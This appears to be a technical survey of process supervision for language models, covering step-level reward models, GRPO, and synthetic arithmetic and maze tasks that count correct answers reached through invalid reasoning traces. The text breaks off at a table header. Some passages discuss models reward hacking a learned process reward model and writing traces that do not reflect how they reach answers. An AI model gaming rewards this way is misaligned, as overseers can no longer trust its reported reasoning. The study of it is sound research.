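# Using synthetic tasks with known ground-truth reasoning to test process supervision

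## Process supervision and why it is hard to test

Process supervision trains language models by rewarding the intermediate steps of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. The difference matters because current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and flawed reasoning can still reach a correct answer. A program can check each step of reasoning in arithmetic or formal logic, but no program can do this for reasoning in ordinary language, so it is difficult to find out whether rewarding steps produces correct reasoning or only text that resembles it.

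A trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. It consists of steps, such as a line of calculation or a single inference, and is valid if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct. A step checker is a program that judges steps mechanically. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model, usually a language model, that reads the problem and the trace so far and outputs a score, such as the probability that the latest step is correct. Unlike a step checker, a PRM can be wrong, and training can push the model that writes the traces towards steps the PRM misjudges.

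In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When a program assigns the score, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program could check any property that code can verify, but it usually compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that this objective does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by guessing and checking.

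### Group relative policy optimisation

The standard training method in this area is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model samples a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward μ, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

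$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model. Older methods train a second large network to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a lot of memory.

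If a model gives four responses to one problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% for groups of eight responses on Big-Math, a collection of more than 200,000 maths problems with known solve rates.

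A process reward can provide a training signal even when all the answers are right. If all four answers are right but one three-step trace contains a bad step, a reward equal to the share of valid steps gives 1, 1, 1 and 0.67, and the flawed response gets an advantage of −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making a gap of one step in three count as much as the gap between a right and a wrong answer in the first example.

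*DeepSeekMath* also contains a version of GRPO that rewards each step separately. A PRM scores every step, the method normalises the scores across the whole group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In the paper's comparison, on a small model, this version did better than the one that scored only whole responses. But because the scores are summed, extra steps that score above average can increase a trace's reward even if they are padding, meaning steps that are true but unnecessary for the solution.

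### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions. Their most outcome-based method sampled many solutions from the model and then trained it on those with the right answer, regardless of the steps. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate the human solutions line by line.

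They also trained two kinds of reward model. One learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the other, a PRM, learned from human annotations. Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before that one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The dataset was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

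Uesato and colleagues reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one step human raters judged wrong. In every row below, the model generated 96 solutions per problem and a selection rule picked one.

| Training | Selection rule | Final-answer error | Trace error |
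|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement against the outcome-trained reward model, no human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

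The first two rows show the main result. The models trained with the two methods got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on right answers alone made far more mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly finds six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubles the six to get the correct answer, 12.

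The trace error rates are much less reliable than the answer error rates, because raters disagreed about which steps were wrong even on grade-school problems. The 19.8% figure is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. For the imitating model, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The two ranges overlap, and each is wider than the gap between the two models.

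Surprisingly, although the outcome-trained reward model was trained without step labels, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally, but they warn that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

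*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition-level problems, and the resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one approach.

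The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed during the experiment and was not trained against the reward model. It produced many solutions per problem, and a reward model picked the best one, which counted as a success if its final answer was right. The PRM succeeded on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, while an outcome-trained reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On questions from science and maths exams too recent for the model to have seen, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

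The two reward models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second, smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and every small reward model was trained on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better at every dataset size. They attribute this to credit assignment, arguing that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label that only marks a solution as wrong adds little information compared with one that locates the error.

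That is good evidence that step labels help a reward model pick out right answers. It doesn't show how many of the chosen traces were valid, because the score depended only on the answer, or what happens when a model trains against the PRM for thousands of updates. Some of the labels are also wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share in PRM800K at about 20%, although its source is a comment in the dataset's public repository.

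### Labels without people, and rewards without steps

Human labels are expensive, so researchers later looked for substitutes. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes the one that became widely used, in which a second model continues the solution several times from the step being labeled. Under "hard estimation" the step counts as good if any continuation reaches the right answer; under "soft estimation" its label is the fraction that do. This method needs only a stored answer for each problem.

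Labels from sampled continuations measure whether a second model can still reach the right answer after a given step. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call this property utility and distinguish it from validity. The labels overrate false steps that the second model goes on to correct, and underrate correct steps in problems too hard for that model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares process reward models trained on labels from people, from a language model acting as judge and from sampled continuations. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in maths solutions, the model trained on human labels did best despite having the least data, and the one trained on sampled continuations did worst despite having the most.

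The best-known published recipe for a reasoning model omitted step rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, using GRPO with 16 responses per question. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the working and the answer in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 itself added a reward for keeping to one language and, for general tasks, reward models of human preference, but the reward on reasoning problems still depended on the final answer.

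DeepSeek had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, DeepSeek says a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the measured reward rises while the quality it is supposed to measure does not. DeepSeek adds that PRMs work well for ranking finished solutions, and that its own failure does not prove the approach hopeless.

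### Why a rising score proves little

When a team trains a model against a PRM and the PRM's scores go up, the scores alone don't show whether the model is reasoning better or has just become better at writing sentences that the PRM scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the second case, in which a model learns "to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

In natural language, an outside judge of the reasoning has to be a person or another model. People are slow, and the ranges in Uesato and colleagues' figures give an idea of how much they disagree. A second model may have learned from similar text and may miss the same errors as the first. Checking only final answers does not help either, because a correct answer can come with an invalid trace, especially on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a ProcessBench figure for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level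 problems, where up to 51.8% of the solutions with a correct answer had an invalid trace.

### What a generated task adds

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using problems for which a program can produce every correct step. The program, called a generator, creates each problem and its solution together, so it can supply any number of new problems of any length, each with a correct solution called a reference trace. For 7 + 5 + 8 + 6, the reference trace is 7 + 5 = 12, 12 + 8 = 20, 20 + 6 = 26. A model's attempt at this sum has four possible outcomes.

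| Outcome | Trace | Stated answer | Outcome reward | Steps that pass a step checker | Results that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid trace | 7+5=12, 12+8=20, 20+6=26 | 26 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Right answer, invalid trace | 7+5=13, 13+8=20, 20+6=26 | 26 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrong answer, valid trace | 7+5=12, 12+8=20, 20+6=26 | 27 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
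| Wrong answer, invalid trace | 7+5=13, 13+8=21, 21+6=27 | 27 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An outcome reward gives the top two rows the same score. With a step checker, anyone can count how often the second row occurs before and after training, without a rater.

Whether the answer is right and whether the trace is valid are therefore separate questions, and neither settles whether the trace is causally used, meaning that the answer depends on it. A model could write three correct lines and still produce 26 by an internal route that doesn't use them. Uesato and colleagues noted that a written trace need not represent what the model computes internally. An experimenter can test for causal use by changing the second line to 12 + 8 = 30 and letting the model continue. If it answers 36, it was using the line. If it answers 26, it either was not using the line or corrected for the error, and the experimenter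 has to look at what it wrote next to decide which.

The last two columns of the table show why the choice of checking rule matters. A step checker tests whether each line follows from the lines before it, while reference matching tests whether each line agrees with the generator's solution. In the bottom row, the model makes one error and then calculates correctly from the wrong number, so the step checker passes two of the three lines and reference matching passes none. In the second row, a second error cancels the first, and reference matching gives the higher score. A reward based on one rule would therefore give a higher score to the trace that the other rule ranks lower.

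Reference matching is also weak because most problems have more than one correct solution. A model that adds from the right (8 + 6 = 14, 14 + 5 = 19, 19 + 7 = 26) makes no mistake but matches the reference only in its last result. Training on that signal teaches the generator's order of steps as much as it teaches addition. Uesato and colleagues tried a related shortcut, training a reward model on step labels that came from string-matching intermediate numerical results. Final-answer error was modestly higher than with human step labels, at 15.9% against 14.1%.

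Step checkers avoid this but need a definition of when a step follows from earlier ones. A checker that tests only the arithmetic would accept 3 + 3 = 6 anywhere in the trace, although the problem contains no 3. A checker that also traces each number back to the problem or an earlier line would reject that step, but it would still accept 12 + 0 = 12, repeated any number of times, if its rules allow adding zero.

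## Grade-school arithmetic: right answers with invalid steps

iGSM is a program that generates word problems in the style of GSM8K and keeps a record of which quantities each answer depends on. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built it to find out whether small models learn to reason or only memorise solution templates. They wanted full control over the training data, because nobody knows how many maths problems a model trained on internet text has already seen. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, later used the same generator to count how often a right answer comes with an invalid trace.

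### How iGSM builds a problem

The generator starts from a hierarchy in which each layer contains the next, such as habitats, animals and organs. It picks a few items from each layer and links items in neighbouring layers to form the structure graph. Each link stands for a number that the problem can state, such as how many manatees live in each salt marsh. The hierarchy also implies totals that the problem doesn't state, such as the number of organs of all kinds in a salt marsh, and the model has to work out how to compute them.

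A second graph, the dependency graph, records which quantities each quantity is calculated from. For every number the problem will state, the generator randomly draws up to four inputs, one of which may be a constant, and writes a sentence relating them. It then shuffles the sentences and adds a question. The reference trace computes only the quantities needed to answer the question, each one after its inputs. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. This keeps the numbers small to avoid mistakes in large-number arithmetic.

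Puduppully and colleagues give a short example in which each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

| Quantity | Symbol | Computation | Result modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
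| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The answer is 14. The walruses play no part in it, and no sentence in the problem mentions the last two quantities.

Difficulty depends on the number of operations. A quantity with t inputs requires max(1, t − 1) operations, so a copy or a plain assignment counts as one and a sum of four inputs counts as three. Every quantity in the table has one or two inputs and so counts as one operation, which gives the problem five in total. Puduppully and colleagues adopted a setting in which models train on problems with up to 15 operations and are then tested on problems with up to 23. Ye and colleagues estimate that the 15-operation problems alone have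 at least 7 billion solution templates, even ignoring numbers, names and sentence order. No template in the test set occurs in training.

### The step checker

Puduppully and colleagues' checker parses the trace and applies four checks. Each step may use only symbols that earlier steps defined. It must use exactly the inputs that the dependency graph lists for the quantity it defines. Its arithmetic must be correct modulo 23. The trace must end by defining the quantity in the question. A trace that passes all four checks is valid. The checker separately compares the stated answer with the true one.

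Writing 21 × 16 = 15 in the last line would fail the arithmetic check. A less obvious error is to compute the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. The sum is still 16 and the answer is still 14, because A and Q are both 21. But the step fails the dependency check because it adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee.

This example separates two kinds of error. Surface errors, such as a garbled sentence, an undefined symbol or a wrong sum, are visible in the trace alone, so an ordinary reader can spot them without knowing the problem well. Finding a dependency error requires comparing the trace with the problem and working out what each step should have used.

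The checker is arguably too strict about the manatees, since the problem states that Q equals A and a maths teacher might accept the substitution. It is also too lax, because it does not check which operation combines the inputs. For the organs per manatee, a model could write Q × w, which is 10 modulo 23. The trace would pass because the inputs are right and the multiplication is computed correctly, but it leads to the wrong answer, 3. In the experiments at 20 operations, the model gave a valid trace but a wrong answer on 132 of 4,096 test problems, and in 124 of those it had multiplied the right quantities in the wrong pairs.

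### The case that models learn to plan

Ye and colleagues trained a small model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on iGSM problems and their reference traces. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid. The model solved about 99% of the 15-operation problems and 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, which were longer than any it had seen. They took this as evidence that the model had learned a general skill, since a model that had memorised templates should fail on longer problems.

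On ordinary test problems, the model also almost never computed a quantity that the question did not need, so its solutions were about as short as possible. A model without a plan could reach the answer by computing everything in the problem. Ye and colleagues argue that to leave out the unneeded quantities, the model has to identify which ones matter before it starts writing.

They then looked for that knowledge inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether a given quantity was needed with 99.8% accuracy on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation ones. Probes on an untrained network did much worse. Other probes showed that the model had also worked out dependencies between quantities that were irrelevant to the question.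 Ye and colleagues conclude that the model plans its solution internally, but they do not claim the same for large models such as GPT-4.

The reported accuracy counts a problem as correct only when the answer is right and the trace is valid, so it cannot show how often a model gets one without the other.

### Counting invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the same recipe. Their "clean" model saw only valid, minimal traces (those with no unneeded steps). It learned by predicting the next token of the reference trace and never received a reward. The table shows its results on 4,096 test problems at each level.

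| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share of right answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces with a surface error | 1 | 56 | 366 |
| Invalid traces with only dependency errors | 19 | 200 | 384 |

On problems within the range of the training data, a right answer almost always comes with a valid trace. At 23 operations, nearly a third of the right answers come with an invalid trace, and about half of those invalid traces pass every surface check. The model's reasoning became less reliable on longer problems, and many of its errors happened not to affect the answer. Nothing in training rewarded the model for hiding anything or for producing an answer without a derivation.

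Almost all the surface errors were traces that failed to parse, often because of an undefined symbol. Some look like typos, as in one trace where the model wrote a capital U after defining a lowercase u. None of the traces that parsed had an arithmetic error.

Of the 384 traces with only dependency errors, 377 had a step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the step still produced the right value, as in the manatee example. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of the wrong value. In 20, the wrong value reached the final calculation but the answer was still right, and in 4 the model never used the wrong value again. In one of the 20, the model got 15 instead of 6 for the number of animals in a wildlife park. The problem then required adding 5 to that number, subtracting the same number and multiplying the result by 9, so any starting value would have given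 the right answer.

These details affect how to interpret the 31.6%. Arithmetic modulo 23 has only 23 possible values, so two unrelated quantities are often equal, and zeros are common enough that a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Errors cancel much less often in ordinary arithmetic. The 234 traces with right values include both coincidences and substitutions that the problem allows. Excluding these 234 leaves 143 traces in which a step used the wrong inputs and got a wrong value, or 6% of the right answers at 23 operations. That is a more conservative estimate of how often the clean model was right by luck, although some unparsed traces may belong in it too.

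The clean model was also weaker than the original. At 23 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of problems, while Ye and colleagues reported 76.8%. If a model at 76.8% answered every other problem correctly with an invalid trace, 23.2% of its right answers would have invalid traces, so it could not have reached the 31.6% figure. The gap between right answers and valid traces therefore depends on how well the model has learned the task. More training did not close the gap. A run with twice as many training steps had the same answer accuracy at 23 operations, and 71% of its right answers had valid traces, compared with 68% before.

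### Training on damaged traces

The other experiments keep the problems and the right answers but change the traces in the training data. For one model, Puduppully and colleagues swapped each trace for one from an unrelated problem. For others, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace, between 10% and 100% of its sentences. They trained one model without traces and another on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not. The figures are the percentage of right answers.

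| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
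| Every quantity computed | 98.9 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |

The swapped model never wrote a valid trace, because its traces named quantities from other problems. In one case it wrote about canned peas and chicken wings, then correctly answered a question about a shark's bones. It still answered 82% of the problems in the training range correctly, so a high score on short problems doesn't show that the trace helped the model reach its answers.

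That 82% comes mostly from easy problems, though. The swapped model correctly answered nearly all problems with up to four operations, 37% of those with ten and 20% of those with fifteen. The model with no trace did at least as well, scoring 58% at ten operations. So swapped traces did not help, and both models probably solved the short problems internally. Beyond the training range, both scored little more than a model that always answers 0. Puduppully and colleagues contrast this with maze search, where models trained on swapped traces in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) did well on unfamiliar mazes.

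Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment on reading-comprehension questions. They fine-tuned small models on traces that named either the correct question category and supporting fact or incorrect ones, but the final answer was always correct. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, and incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy. Subbarao Kambhampati is an author of all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

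The shuffled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, none of the model's traces passed the checker, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model with no trace. In one example, however, the model wrote an unreadable block of tokens and then began its first readable steps with B = 13 and K = 22, the correct values of two quantities it needed. The block had kept the intermediate results and lost only the sentences around them. The experiment shows that a trace can help without being readable, but it does not show that the content of the trace is irrelevant, and accuracy fell steadily as the shuffling increased.

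None of these comparisons directly tests whether the written steps cause the answer, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure this. The comparison with the no-trace model makes it likely that the clean model relies on its written steps for long problems, but it may not need them for short ones, even when it writes a perfect trace.

### Short solutions as evidence of planning

The short solutions that Ye and colleagues cite as evidence may have a simpler explanation. Every trace in the training data was minimal, so the model may just have copied that style. The model trained to compute every quantity provides a way to check this. Problems with 15 operations contain 2.66 unneeded quantities on average, and 38% contain none.

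| Training traces | Unneeded quantities per trace | Traces with none |
|---|---|---|
| All minimal | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| 10% minimal, 90% computing everything | 1.20 | 73.9% |
| All computing everything | 2.45 | 40.2% |

The last model included almost everything it could. Models on this task therefore do not become concise on their own, although a small share of minimal examples has a large effect. The effect on answer accuracy was mixed. The model that computed everything did worse than the clean model at 15 operations (86.5% against 98.8%) and at 20 (75.3% against 83.3%), but better at 23 (68.7% against 58.0%), where two runs of the clean recipe also differ by about ten points. The checker doesn't penalise padding, so a process reward built on it would not train the model to leave out unneeded steps.

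A more serious problem is that every iGSM training question is about the last quantity in the dependency graph, the one that nothing else depends on. A model that always works towards that quantity will compute exactly what is needed to answer the question, without considering the question itself. To test whether models use the question or just work towards the last quantity, Puduppully and colleagues generated "widened" problems with many more irrelevant sentences. They also took existing problems and asked about a different quantity. The results below are for problems generated with 20 operations.

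| Problem | Question | Right answers | Right answers with a padded trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Standard | About another quantity | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| Widened | Original | 67.6% | 1.3% |
| Widened | About another quantity | 76.3% | 9.6% |

The model got fewer problems right when they included extra irrelevant sentences, but it computed hardly any unneeded quantities. Changing the question led it to compute many more. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities it computed were part of the chain leading to the original endpoint, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of those it could have added. For example, if the manatee problem asks only for the salivary glands, the model tends to go on and compute the organs as well, but it almost never computes the walruses.

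Ye and colleagues had already asked such questions and seen the extra steps. Their probes usually classed the extra quantities as needed, so they concluded that the model had made a planning error. Puduppully and colleagues think the model was following a habit from training and that the standard test cannot distinguish this from planning.

They are right about the standard test, but their figures don't support the view that the model ignores the question. Even in the widened problems, the model still gave a minimal trace for more than 90% of the new questions it answered correctly. It seems to select quantities according to the question most of the time, with a bias towards the endpoint it was trained on. They also ran no probes, so Ye and colleagues' probing evidence stands, but we can no longer infer from a short solution that the model planned it.

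### Filtering training data by the final answer

We can't infer from models of this size, trained by imitation, how often a large model makes such errors under RLVR. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies a closer setting, with rewards for verified arithmetic steps on problems built from similar graphs. But the iGSM counts are directly relevant to a common way of making training data, in which a model writes many solutions and is then trained on those with the right final answer.

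On problems with 23 operations, 42% of the clean model's traces were valid. Keeping only those with a right answer would raise the share to 68%. Also removing traces with surface errors would raise it to 81%, and the remaining invalid traces would all have correct arithmetic. The filter works worst on problems harder than the training data, which are the ones a team would most like to add.

Puduppully and colleagues did not train a new model on the filtered traces, so they could not measure how much harm the invalid ones would do. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions per problem and trained on the ones that passed a filter. One filter checked only the answer. A stricter one also recalculated the arithmetic, checked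 for named quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. In the first round, the stricter filter rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. Over the five rounds, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.8% with the answer filter and to 91.0% with the stricter one, but fell to 73.2% without any filter.

The comparison favours checking steps, but Zhang's extra checks all test for surface errors. They would accept the manatee step that uses the wrong quantity. They also pass a solution if 80% of its recognisable calculations are correct, or if it has no recognisable calculations. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how many solutions were invalid. Zhang also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model trained to think at length, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

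*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found a similar advantage when training a PRM that writes out its reasoning about each step. A PRM trained on 65,000 examples of such reasoning whose step verdicts matched known step labels was substantially better at guiding a search for solutions than one trained on 128,000 examples filtered only by the final verdict.

Strict filtering can also discard useful steps, because a trace with a wrong answer can contain many good ones. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), models can improve by training on a stronger model's traces even when every trace ends in a wrong answer, sometimes more than by training on human solutions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, and one trained on the 421 with right answers scored 43.3%. The difference is two problems on a thirty-problem exam, and filtering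 had removed more than half the traces, including most of the long attempts at hard problems. Still, the final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the steps, whether it is right or wrong. In iGSM, a program can check the steps and keep the good part of a failed attempt, but only because the generator has recorded what every step should depend on.

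## Maze search: true, swapped and reinforced traces

An iGSM trace is a derivation in which every line should contribute to the answer, whereas a maze-search trace is a log of everything a search algorithm tried, including dead ends. In *Beyond Semantics*, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models on such logs, then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and measured the effect on the traces, which the iGSM studies did not do.

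### How A* search becomes a trace

A* (read "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. On a grid, it keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. Here the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly picks the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it stops and reads off the path.

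In the training data, "create x y cG cH" records that the cell (x, y) joined the open list. G and H are the two numbers in the cell's score. "close x y cG cH" records that the cell moved to the closed list. As an example, a three-by-three grid has the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0).

| Trace | Open list afterwards |
|---|---|
| close 0 0 c0 c2, create 0 1 c1 c3 | (0,1) |
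| close 0 1 c1 c3, create 1 1 c2 c2, create 0 2 c2 c4 | (1,1), (0,2) |
| close 1 1 c2 c2, create 2 1 c3 c1, create 1 2 c3 c3 | (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) |
| close 2 1 c3 c1, create 2 0 c4 c0, create 2 2 c4 c2 | (2,0), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2) |
| close 2 0 c4 c0 | Goal closed |

The final answer is the plan, a list of the cells on the path: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0).

The validator is a step checker that replays the operations on its own open and closed lists. It looks for seven types of error.

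| Error | Example on this grid |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | "create 1 1 c2", which lacks a number |
| Wall exploration | Creating (1,0) |
| Invalid neighbour | Creating (2,1) straight after closing (0,1) |
| Already closed | Returning to (0,1) after closing it |
| Not in open list | Closing (2,1) before creating it |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The trace above, followed by a plan that goes round through (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2) |
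| Goal not reached | Stopping before closing (2,0) |

A plan is correct if it leads from the start to the goal through free cells, even if it isn't the shortest. The detour in the mismatch example is therefore a correct plan with an invalid trace. The seven errors don't include closing cells in the wrong order, so a trace that explored (0,2) before (1,1) would pass even though it breaks A*'s rule. This checker therefore accepts padding, as the one for iGSM does.

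### Models trained on true traces

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open language model, but started from random weights and cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Each main model was trained on 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One training set was generated with Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two cells. The other used the method from Searchformer, an earlier model trained on A* traces. This method turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random, which produces cave-like mazes with many loops.

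The test sets had 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. Besides the two already mentioned, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search make mazes without loops, and those from depth-first search have long corridors. The drunkard's walk makes cave-like spaces by clearing cells along a random path. The table shows the percentage of plans that were correct and, in brackets, the percentage of those correct plans that had a valid trace.

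| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson mazes, no traces | Trained on Wilson mazes, true traces | Trained on Wilson mazes, swapped traces | Trained on random-wall caves, true traces | Trained on random-wall caves, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
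| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Random-wall caves | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

With true traces, most correct plans came with a valid trace, but the share fell on longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues measured this by training another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens.

| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct plans | Correct plans with a valid trace |
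|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (training range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last row covers 81 correct plans, 42 of them with valid traces. The decline resembles the one in iGSM, but the all-or-nothing measure exaggerates how much the steps got worse. An operation takes five tokens, so the longest traces have 800 to 900 operations, and a single error invalidates the whole trace. If errors were independent, one in about 1,300 operations would produce the 51.8%. The same calculation for a typical trace in the training range gives one in about 3,500, so the steps did get worse, but almost all of them were still correct. Valmeekam and colleagues defend the strict measure because they wanted a guarantee about the whole trace. The measure is reasonable for deciding whether a trace proves its answer, but it is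 a poor guide to how much of the search the model got right.

Mismatch errors, in which a legal search is followed by a plan that does not match it, are more direct evidence that the plan can diverge from the trace. They occurred in 8.2% of the Wilson model's responses across all five test sets.

### Swapped traces

The swapped models were trained on mazes that each had the correct plan but the trace of a different maze. They never wrote a valid trace, and typically began by closing a cell that was not the start. Yet on familiar mazes they matched the models trained on true traces, and on unfamiliar ones they often beat them, most clearly on the drunkard's-walk caves (95.4% against 62.1%). A second pair of models with different starting weights scored 87.8% and 66.3% there, so the gap was not specific to one run.

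Training on a mix of true and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their correctness.

The advantage disappeared in a larger model pretrained on ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* operations written as English sentences.

| Fine-tuning traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random-wall caves |
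|---|---|---|---|---|---|
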